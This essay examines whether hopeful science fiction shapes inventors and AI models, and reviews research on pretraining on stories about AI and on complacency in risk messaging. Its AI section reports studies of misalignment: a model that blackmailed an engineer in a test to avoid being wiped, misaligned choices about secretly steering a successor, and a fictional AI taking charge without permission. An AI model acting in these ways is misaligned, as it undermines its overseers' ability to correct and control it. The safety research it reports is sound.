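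It is also unclear how much science fiction influenced Google Earth. Shenoy names Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* as a major influence, and one of the program's creators has said the same, but another has credited *Powers of Ten*, a short educational film. Inventors may sincerely misremember where an idea came from, and they may credit a famous novel rather than a competitor's product because the novel makes a better story.

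There is also a selection problem. Suppose 80% of engineers watched *Star Trek* when they were young. Then about 80% of those who later invented something important would have watched it too, even if the show had no effect. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare viewers with similar people who didn't watch. Lists of successful predictions also leave out failures, such as the *Star Trek* transporter that beams people down to planets, which nobody has come close to building.

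In some of the examples, the technology came before the fiction. Jules Verne published *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* in 1869 and 1870, after seeing a model of the *Plongeur*, a submarine the French navy had launched in 1863. AT&T demonstrated video calls at the New York World's Fair in 1964, two years before *Star Trek* began, although other fiction had imagined them long before.

Better evidence comes from inventors who recorded a story's effect early or acted on it in a way others could check. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, read H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as a teenager. In 1899 he climbed a cherry tree and imagined a machine that could reach Mars, and he marked the anniversary in his diary for decades. The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic war, in 1932. Two years later he filed a patent on the nuclear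 chain reaction. He later said that he had read the book as fiction and that it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen. But when he thought of the chain reaction, he already knew from Wells what it might lead to, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

These cases support the view that fiction can influence technologists, but they don't show that optimistic fiction does it best. One of the novels is about an alien invasion. In the other, atomic bombs destroy cities, though a world government and lasting peace follow.

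Researchers have also searched published papers for references to science fiction. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) criticized the evidence of influence as mostly anecdotal. It searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six science fiction terms. Only 83 papers, about 1.4%, contained relevant references. They covered subjects such as robots, new kinds of interface and changes to the human body. A related paper, *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), includes a search for *Star Trek* in a large library of computing papers.

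Such counts could mislead in either direction. One researcher might add a film to liven up an introduction after finishing the work, while another might leave out the novel that inspired the work because citing it would look unserious. Patents have the same limitation. In 2011 Samsung cited a scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Apple accused it of copying the iPad's design. The scene shows people using flat tablets, but a resemblance can't prove that any designer got the idea from the film.

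Survey experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but the few on this subject measure the attitudes of ordinary people. In 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet a humanlike robot. Those who first read a short science fiction story about it found it less eerie and were more willing to adopt such a robot than those who read a factual leaflet or nothing. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their study also included an experiment, but this finding is a correlation. Neither study recruited engineers or tracked what participants later built.

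An earlier XPRIZE may come closest to a practical test of Stephenson's theory. *Star Trek*'s doctors diagnose patients with a handheld device called a tricorder, and XPRIZE offered $10 million to anyone who could make one. MPO's *Winners Announced for Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE* (2017) reports that the two leading teams "nearly met" the benchmarks for diagnosing 13 conditions. A fictional device had given many engineers the same goal, much as the theory predicts. But XPRIZE, rather than the television show, supplied the list of diseases, the accuracy targets and the chance at millions of dollars.

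### Copying the gadget and missing the warning

The British science fiction writer Charles Stross accepts that stories influence technologists and thinks the results have been awful. He called a 2023 talk in Stuttgart "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", after an internet joke in which a company proudly builds the horror that a novelist had warned against. Willison (2023) quotes his main charge, that rich men read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". In a longer extract in *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living*, Stross adds that Silicon Valley billionaires have built a political ideology on old science fiction that they read uncritically. In a later essay, he stressed that authors write to entertain and earn a living, and that any foresight is coincidental.

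Neal Stephenson invented the word *metaverse* for his novel *Snow Crash* (1992), in which people put on goggles to escape an America that private companies have carved up. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual and augmented reality. XPRIZE mentioned the word when it listed Stephenson's qualifications as a judge.

According to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), Karl Schroeder, who wrote for Hieroglyph, warns like Stross against relying on the ideas of twentieth-century science fiction. His warning is awkward for Hieroglyph, which Stephenson described as a throwback to the optimism of the genre's Golden Age.

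Stross is worried about a few people with enough money to build what they like. HackerNoon's *The Trouble with Blaming Sci Fi for Silicon Valleys Obsessions* replies that hardly anyone in a supermarket is talking about living on Mars or moving into the metaverse, which is true but doesn't address his worry. A blogger gives a more interesting reply in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, and wonders whether someone should fund more utopian stories for future leaders to draw on. Better novels should help if powerful people are going to copy them.

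Better novels might not be enough, because readers can ignore the politics of a utopia as easily as the warning in a dystopia. Iain M. Banks, a socialist, wrote the Culture novels about a generous society without money, in which people live alongside superintelligent machines. Elon Musk, who later became the richest man in the world, named SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in the novels and borrowed Banks's term "neural lace" when talking about brain implants.

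A commissioned story could reduce this risk by making the safeguards part of the invention. If a novel's plot depends on who can shut down an AI system, an engineer can't copy the whole system without noticing the off-switch. But even readers who understand a warning may not act on it for long. Szilard kept his patent secret because he feared atomic weapons, but in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to support uranium research because he feared Germany would build them first.

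### Weak stories and good publicity

Plots need trouble, so a happy future gives a writer less to work with, and a sponsor who asks for hope may get three minutes of smiling people and clean cities. The Hieroglyph anthology shows that hopeful stories can still include trouble. The Finch and Pea's *Can science fiction cure our innovation starvation?* (2014) called the anthology excellent, and Doctorow's contribution won the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award for short science fiction. Doctorow described the stories as hopeful rather than optimistic or pessimistic. His has plenty of setbacks, and its heroes are hardware hackers, so it didn't strictly follow Stephenson's rule against hackers. *The Gifted* also includes trouble, starting with a bereavement. Writers probably have more room when a brief asks for a hopeful direction than when it asks for a pleasant world.

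The suspicion that the project is publicity is harder to answer, because a good film can also be good advertising. The Future Vision brief didn't require entrants to praise AI or use it, and Stephenson, Tyson and Roddenberry had reputations to protect. But the brief asked for a future that technology has improved, and Google described the aim as "technology-forward". A film about a happy society that had decided not to build superintelligence might have satisfied the written rules, but it would have been odd for these backers to finance it. Foresight's course gallery, by contrast, includes worlds where the big technology companies have lost their dominance.

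XPRIZE could resolve some of the doubt by publishing the judges' scores and a summary of what the 2,500 entries were about. Outsiders could then check whether films in which AI companies are restrained or broken up scored lower than equally well-made films celebrating those companies.

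## Optimistic stories as training data for AI models

Developers train AI models on text that includes novels, scripts and plot summaries, which gives people a newer reason to write hopeful stories. On the Existential Hope podcast in June 2026, Peter Diamandis argued that AI systems are learning how to behave from dystopian science fiction, and that the Future Vision XPRIZE would give them a different future to learn from (Foresight Institute, *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*). As his main evidence, he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and that researchers had traced this to its training data.

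If Diamandis is right, a hopeful story could do some good even if no engineer or official ever reads it.

### From a story to a model's behaviour

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Roland and So (2026) point out in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that the most popular training datasets have included large collections of novels since the first generation of GPT. In *post-training*, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They give it good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

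Stories could matter because it is easier to predict what someone will say next if you know what kind of person is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses *persona* to mean the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A model trained on courtroom dramas learns to continue a prosecutor's speech differently from a defendant's. Similarly, a model trained on stories about AI can learn how AI characters usually behave. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may respond as those characters would. Post-training changes this a great deal, but it can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned earlier.

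A model's behaviour is *misaligned* when it goes against what the developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* occurs when an AI behaves this way because it was trained on writing that says AIs will. Some people call the general idea *hyperstition*, meaning a fiction that helps to make itself true. *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the topic.

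### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled experiment. It compared four models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on text from which the researchers had removed most material about AI, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

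The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the models had gone through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

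| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. They also lowered the model's average scores on seven standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

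The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Adding examples of bad behaviour to the training data raised the share of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the questions those examples covered, and not at all on the others. After post-training, that model behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise misbehaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away. A model that guessed at random would give misaligned answers 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as portrayals of villainous AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the villains.

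The effect of bad documents also depends on when they appear in training. When Tice and colleagues saved them for the last 1% of training before post-training, the misaligned share reached 74%. After post-training it was still 43%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A developer who ended pretraining with many documents about evil AI would have reason to worry, but developers choose what goes into that final stage, and they usually choose text they consider especially useful.

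### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

The blackmail that Diamandis mentioned happened in a test. A model read company emails showing that it was about to be wiped and that the man responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed such scenarios to leave the model no harmless way to achieve its goal, and knew of no similar case in real use when it published them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) reported how Anthropic had reduced this behaviour. It concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model was using tools in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and did what an AI in such a story would do. A related test about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

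They then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misalignment. A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has used the techniques in the post for every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

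Advice was more efficient training data than fiction, though. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on just 3 million tokens of chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, and the average misbehaviour rate on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. They believe models learn more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of right action alone. Advice can include such explanations, as can stories that narrate a character's thinking.

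These results also don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, a weaker claim than Diamandis's. A critic on LessWrong, in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, suggests that the model could have been imitating human blackmailers, such as an employee about to lose a job, or that reinforcement learning had given it a weak drive for power. Enough good examples might overcome either cause. One commenter replied that the stories' effect at least showed that pretraining affects behaviour even after standard post-training. That is true, but it doesn't show that stories about AI were responsible for the blackmail. A better test would remove only fiction about hostile AIs from one model's training text and only fiction about human blackmailers from another's, then compare the two models.

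### When later training outweighs the stories

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), from OpenAI, tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on the same amount about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

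On questions like those in the original experiment, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chats, the good and bad documents usually led to similar behaviour, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, all three did about equally well on average. OpenAI suspects that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind makes it easier for a model to learn to avoid it. The results are preliminary, and more text or earlier training might have worked better.

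Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found another weakness. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a fair-minded charter rather than maximise profit. They then showed it 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of those examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%, though the model could still recite the charter and said it preferred to follow rules.

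This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that stories will give a model lasting values. Commercial training involves a huge number of tasks, and some of them very likely reward shortcuts. However, the setting is artificial, and the researchers ran most versions only once.

Other results are more favourable to early training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training could still end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended values they were trained on first. Minder and colleagues added short first-person comments, in the voice of an assistant with good values, to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The model followed its guidelines better and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments appeared from the start of pretraining than when they appeared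 only at the end. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in a larger one.

Even there, the benefit depended on post-training that matched the persona in the comments. A model can otherwise know all about a kind and honest AI without acting like one. Later training can also improve behavior a lot by itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

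### Novels written for machines

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a funding proposal, Aaron Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about a trillion words, of which a billion are fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction. That leaves 300 million words about good AIs. He thought he could double that amount for about $7,000, since a model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars. He wrote that any plan that relies on the internet being nice is "already doomed", but he wanted to try anyway. He received $5,000 from ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

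In November 2025 the project, called Hyperstition, released 5,000 AI-written novels. The novels retell classics that are out of copyright, as Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays*. *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gains a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". He said that people at AI labs were already experimenting with the novels. A second collection features an invented kind of angelic being, which has the advantage that no existing story portrays it as a villain. Developers could train a model on these stories and then tell the model that it is one of these beings.

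Tice and colleagues tested two collections that closely match these, one of 5,219 rewritten classics and one of 28,872 stories about an invented being. Both did much worse than the researchers' own synthetic documents. The model trained on the second collection behaved better than the ordinary model when told that it was the invented being. But the researchers had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which reduces misalignment by itself, so the stories may not account for all of the improvement.

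The rewritten classics made up nearly 2% of the text in the final stage of pretraining, so a shortage of good AI fiction doesn't explain this result. Tice and colleagues suggest that novels spend too many words on scenery, plot and other characters. Their own documents were short and dense, and resembled the test questions, which probably also helped. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's reasoning, or because its models are more capable.

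### Whether hopeful culture would help

These experiments give developers a reason to write stories for their models, but they provide much less support for prizes for human storytellers. If the roughly 2,500 treatments for the Future Vision XPRIZE all filled twelve pages at 300 words a page, they would add about 9 million words, or less than 0.001% of a trillion-word training set. Anthropic used a similar amount of fiction in its first story experiment, but trained on it in a separate, concentrated stage. A developer who wanted to do the same could generate suitable stories without a prize. A hit film could have more influence because people would write reviews, jokes and fan fiction about it for years, but most entries won't become hits.

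The qualities that make a story good for people can make it worse as training data. Readers want suspense and dislike repetition, while a model seems to learn best from many plain accounts of an AI weighing a decision. Those accounts do not have to be enjoyable, so they will do little to help the public picture a better future.

A story about a good society may also contain little about how an AI should behave. A novel set in 2045 could describe clean cities, short working weeks and cured diseases while its AI systems stay in the background. It might inspire voters, but a model trained on it would learn little about what to do when someone wants to shut the model down. A grim story about an honest AI in a ruined country might be more useful as training data.

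The two aims can conflict. People may find the apparently uninvited caretaker in *The Gifted* comforting, but as training data it is an example of an AI taking charge without permission because it means well. A version written for models would have the AI ask first and accept a refusal.

The experiments also don't give people a good reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues' good documents often discuss the danger themselves, describing the misaligned option and explaining why the AI rejects it. The LessWrong critic adds that a very capable AI wouldn't need fiction to discover that power is useful for almost any goal. The critic also argues that if frightening stories do make models dangerous, the company that trains on those stories is responsible and can remove the worst ones from its data.

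## Whether hopeful visions make people complacent about catastrophe

The existential hope program assumes that good pictures of the future don't make catastrophe more likely (premise 5), but they could if they leave readers feeling that things will turn out fine. With human readers, critics worry most about the pleasant stories. Developers can measure what a story does to a model and leave it out of the training data if it does harm, but nobody can test a story on the public that neatly.

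According to the complacency argument, a vivid picture of a good outcome makes it seem more likely, or lets people enjoy it as though it had already happened. Either way, they put less effort into preventing disaster, and because some of that effort would have worked, disaster becomes more likely. If a reader was never going to do anything about AI risk, that reader's complacency doesn't make disaster more likely.

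Supporters of existential hope argue nearly the opposite, that vivid depictions of catastrophe make people give up by convincing them that nothing they do matters. In 2018, Moore recommended Duettmann's website to anyone who had felt frozen by the size of humanity's problems. *I have no future*, an academic commentary on climate "doomism", argues that despair undermines action and makes social change less likely. Hopeful visions could make some people complacent, and gloomy ones could make others give up. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly on topics other than AI.

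### Fantasies and expectations

The main evidence for the complacency argument comes from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, who also worked on the study linking upbeat newspaper articles to falling share prices. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished two kinds of positive thinking. An *expectation* is a judgement of how likely a wanted outcome is. A *fantasy* is a series of images of that outcome, which can be enjoyable even if the outcome is unlikely. They measured both in four groups of people facing something difficult, then followed up to see how each person had fared.

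| Group | Outcome | Correlation with positive expectations | Correlation with positive fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 graduating students in Munich | Job offers after two years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 American students with a crush | Relationship begun within about five months | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| 117 American students taking a course | Change in grade over six weeks | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| 51 German patients having a hip replaced | Hip movement two weeks after surgery | 0.27 | −0.43 |

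Each correlation adjusts for the other kind of thinking, because people with high expectations also tended to have pleasant fantasies. In every group, people with higher expectations did better, while those with more pleasant fantasies did worse. Job-seekers with more pleasant fantasies also sent out fewer applications, and students with such fantasies studied less. Oettingen and Mayer expected this pattern only for hard goals, and preventing an AI catastrophe is certainly one. Picturing a piece of cake is enough to make someone reach for it, but someone who pictures a career may enjoy the picture and put off the work.

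These studies can't show that the fantasies caused the failures, and some of the correlations are much weaker without the adjustment (−0.10 for the students with a crush). The encouraging findings about expectations are also limited. High expectations correlated with more effort only among the students taking the course. Confident job-seekers sent out no more applications than others, perhaps because they had good records and needed fewer. Participants were also predicting their own success at something they had some experience with. Nobody has experience of superintelligence going well, and a citizen who expects it to go well may reasonably conclude that someone else is taking care of it.

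Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tested whether such fantasies cause a loss of energy. In their first experiment, 164 female students imagined wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half were then told that everything about the shoes was wonderful, and the other half were asked whether it really was. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell very slightly in the first group, by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury, and hardly changed in the second. In another experiment, students who imagined winning a $200 essay prize felt less energetic than students who imagined the contest going badly (2.18 against 2.75 on a five-point scale).

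The third experiment is the most relevant because it followed people after they left the laboratory. Students who imagined a perfect week ahead felt less energetic than students who wrote down whatever they thought about the week, and seven days later they reported having accomplished less. But only 40 people completed the experiment and the difference in accomplishment was barely significant, so it needs to be repeated with many more people.

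The comparison group's answers help to explain the result. Raters found doubts, problems or obstacles in 95% of the ordinary accounts of the coming week, but in only 44% of the perfect ones. People seem to include obstacles when they think about the future without instructions. By this standard, the 2023 workshop's "Flying Cows" is close to the perfect accounts, while AI Pathways, which includes blackouts and lasting poverty, is closer to the ordinary ones. Mentioning obstacles may not be enough, though. Among the hip patients, how pleasant the fantasy felt predicted recovery, but how idealised raters judged it to be did not.

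These findings don't necessarily contradict Fernando's experiments, in which people who wrote about a utopia became more willing to act. The studies measured different things, and imagining a better society differs from imagining that you have won a prize. Fernando's team also suspected that participants compared their utopias with the present, which is what Oettingen recommends.

### Mental contrasting and how it would change a vision

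In mental contrasting, people imagine a future they want and then the obstacles to it. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) found in experiments that this brings people's commitment into line with their expectations. People who expect to succeed commit themselves, while those who doubt they will succeed let go of the wish. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) reports that the method also works when people contrast a feared future with something good in the present that stands in its way. A warning about AI could therefore use the same method as a hopeful vision.

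Later researchers often add a plan of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 24 samples in which people used both techniques. On average, these people came 0.34 standard deviations closer to their goals than comparison groups did, or about 0.24 after a correction for unpublished studies. But the two largest studies, of people taking online courses, contained 87% of the participants and found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. Sessions with an experimenter worked better than written materials (0.47 against 0.28), so a scenario published on a website may help people less than a guided session would.

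Suppose a hopeful vision describes 2035, when AI has helped doctors cure most cancers, but doesn't suggest anything readers could do to help bring that about. A version that uses mental contrasting would add that companies first had to stop releasing models before anyone had tested them properly. It would then prompt readers to identify what prevents this where they work. An engineer at an AI company might answer that managers set the release date before the test results come in. The engineer's plan could be: "If the tests aren't finished a day before release, I will ask for a delay in writing."

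Foresight's course worksheet already asks students what unintended consequences their technology has. It would need only one more question, about what the student could do and when. However, readers who conclude that they can't overcome the obstacle might stop trying, as Oettingen's theory predicts, though the evidence for that part of the theory is shaky. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to replicate a related finding. Among people with low expectations, those who had used mental contrasting didn't differ from those who had thought about something irrelevant.

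### Whether fear paralyses people

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who say that frightening messages make people defensive and rarely work, and supporters who say that such messages improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) analysed 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and mostly sided with supporters of fear appeals. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw one ahead of about 61% of those who didn't. Messages worked better when they also assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in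 which fear made things worse, even when messages lacked this assurance.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that doom paralyses people, though earlier meta-analyses had found that frightening messages had no effect or even a harmful one. There is also much better evidence about what people say than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that one, frightening information about tetanus raised vaccination no more than plain information did.

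Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear works better for actions people need to take only once. Someone frightened by tetanus can get vaccinated this week, but there is no comparable step for someone frightened by superintelligence. Climate change is a closer match to AI, and the results there are mixed. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that gloomy climate messages made people more likely to spread the word but less willing to put effort into a task that led to tree planting. They suggest that one person's action can seem futile when the stakes are enormous.

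### What hope does in climate communication

Climate researchers have studied hope far more than AI researchers have. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, defined broadly to include both supporting a policy and looking for information. Hopeful people were slightly more engaged on average (a correlation of 0.18), but the kind of hope mattered much more than the amount. Engagement had a correlation of 0.40 with hope about one's own ability to act, and −0.40 with hope based on the belief that climate change isn't a problem.

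Correlations like these don't show that giving people hope will change what they do. When researchers tried to create hope with a message or exercise, engagement rose by only 0.08 standard deviations. Messages saying that society is able to solve the problem had almost no effect (0.05). These messages come closest to existential hope in its newer sense, the belief that people can build a flourishing future. Longer activities, such as playing a climate simulation, had a much larger effect (0.49), but this figure comes from two studies with no comparison group. Apart from one outlier, the messages that raised hope most did not raise engagement more than the others, so hope may not be why some messages worked.

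*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) provides the clearest example of hope leading to complacency. In its main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message made climate change seem less of a personal risk and caused less distress than the pessimistic one, and as a result people were less motivated to do anything about emissions. However, the message described progress already made, which a vision of 2035 does not do unless it implies that the AI industry has the risks under control.

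A message about a future where humanity has succeeded is a better comparison. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) showed Americans a climate future in which humanity succeeds, one in which it fails, or both side by side. They found that the positive messages had both benefits and risks. One risk that the complacency argument leaves out is that readers may argue against the message, because a happy ending seems unrealistic or because they dislike the policies that led to it. This reaction makes people less willing to help without making them complacent.

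Pessimism can be useful too. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated "constructive doubt", such as thinking that most people won't change their own behaviour, from fatalistic doubt, the belief that humans can't affect the climate. It also separated "constructive hope" that humanity will rise to the occasion from "false hope" that nature will take care of the problem. Constructive hope and constructive doubt both went with greater willingness to sign petitions and support climate policies, while false hope and fatalistic doubt went with less. For AI, this suggests that whether a vision leaves readers cheerful matters less than whether it leaves them thinking that the outcome depends on what people do.

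### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI messages tested a related worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software and job losses. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three surveys in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic, either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

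The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one survey, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading them, but this result was borderline and didn't recur in the next survey. People worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

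If worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another, perhaps hope doesn't make them worry less either. Comparing people who read about AI's benefits with people who read nothing would test this. Hoes and Gilardi asked both groups about catastrophic risk and charted their answers, but their article focuses on whether one worry distracts from another. It doesn't estimate how much the headlines about benefits lowered fear of catastrophe, if they did. Some participants could also sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real effort than giving a rating. The data are public, so someone could study complacency without running a new survey.

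Newer work supports part of what the existential hope program says about gloom. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that messages about extinction had not led to lasting public mobilisation. They blamed the tendency to avoid thinking about death, the difficulty of grasping exponential growth, and the lack of connection to people's own lives. But they proposed talking about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than good futures. They work for campaign and policy organisations, which gives them practical experience as well as an interest in new campaigns. Since they wrote, in November 2025, YouGov has reported a quick rise in concern.

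Experts are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read short pieces about safety. Their concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A hopeful scenario of the same length probably wouldn't reassure them much either.

Event organisers could easily collect better evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which audience members at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 reported, before and after the talk, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. Foresight could ask the same questions at its own events to find out whether a day of hopeful futures lowers people's estimates of the danger.

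### Who could become complacent

Americans aren't currently complacent about AI. In October's AP-NORC poll, only 8% of adults said AI was developing too slowly. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A newsletter with 17,000 subscribers and a handful of short films will hardly change that. Hopeful visions might make people complacent if they spread much further, but most people do little about AI risk however worried they are, so reassuring them would do less harm than you might expect from the polls. The main harm would come if voters stopped caring whether their representatives regulate AI.

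Complacency would matter much more among people who build AI, invest in it or write the rules than among the general public. One engineer who postpones a safety test may have more effect than thousands of complacent newsletter readers. Surveys suggest that these groups also see AI differently from the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that in earlier surveys, elite groups such as chief executives, academics and policymakers were optimistic about AI's benefits. It also cites a comparison in which American voters rated large-scale risks to society as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Much of this research predates the AI agents of 2026, and there are few surveys of politicians, so the gap may be different today.

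Existential hope workshops are for scientists and founders, and employees of AI companies have advised on the scenarios. As Mudd pointed out, people who build the technology already have detailed pictures of good futures, but their pictures of disaster tend to be vague. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives two reasons the pictures of disaster may stay vague. People are reluctant to publish a detailed route to extinction in case someone follows it. Also, if a person can describe a route in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so it can't be a good example of what such an intelligence might do.

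But ignorance of the danger isn't the main problem among the people building AI. Hoes and Gilardi quote the 2023 statement in which chief executives and leading scientists said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the executives' companies kept building it. A hopeful vision may affect such people by making delay seem more harmful, without making the danger seem smaller. Rudolf and Florence argue that AI could speed up medicine until it can cure every cause of death, and that we should reach that point as fast as possible, though they also take the risk of extinction seriously. An engineer who accepts both points could work very hard, without complacency, and still cut a safety test short.

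Investors and officials have other reasons to prefer good news. An investor loses money if AI development pauses, and an official who expects abundance can put off an unpopular rule until after the next election. Nobody appears to have tested whether positive visions increase these temptations. Researchers could give officials either a hopeful scenario or a neutral one, then ask them to divide a budget between promoting AI and inspecting it.

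Nielsen's case shows that enthusiasm doesn't always make people who build AI complacent. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt whether he should have, and considered taking his popular book on neural networks offline. He describes science as part of his identity and says the conflict is sometimes gut-wrenching. He still calls himself an optimist of sorts, but his optimism led him to write a long essay about what could go wrong.

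### Having more to lose

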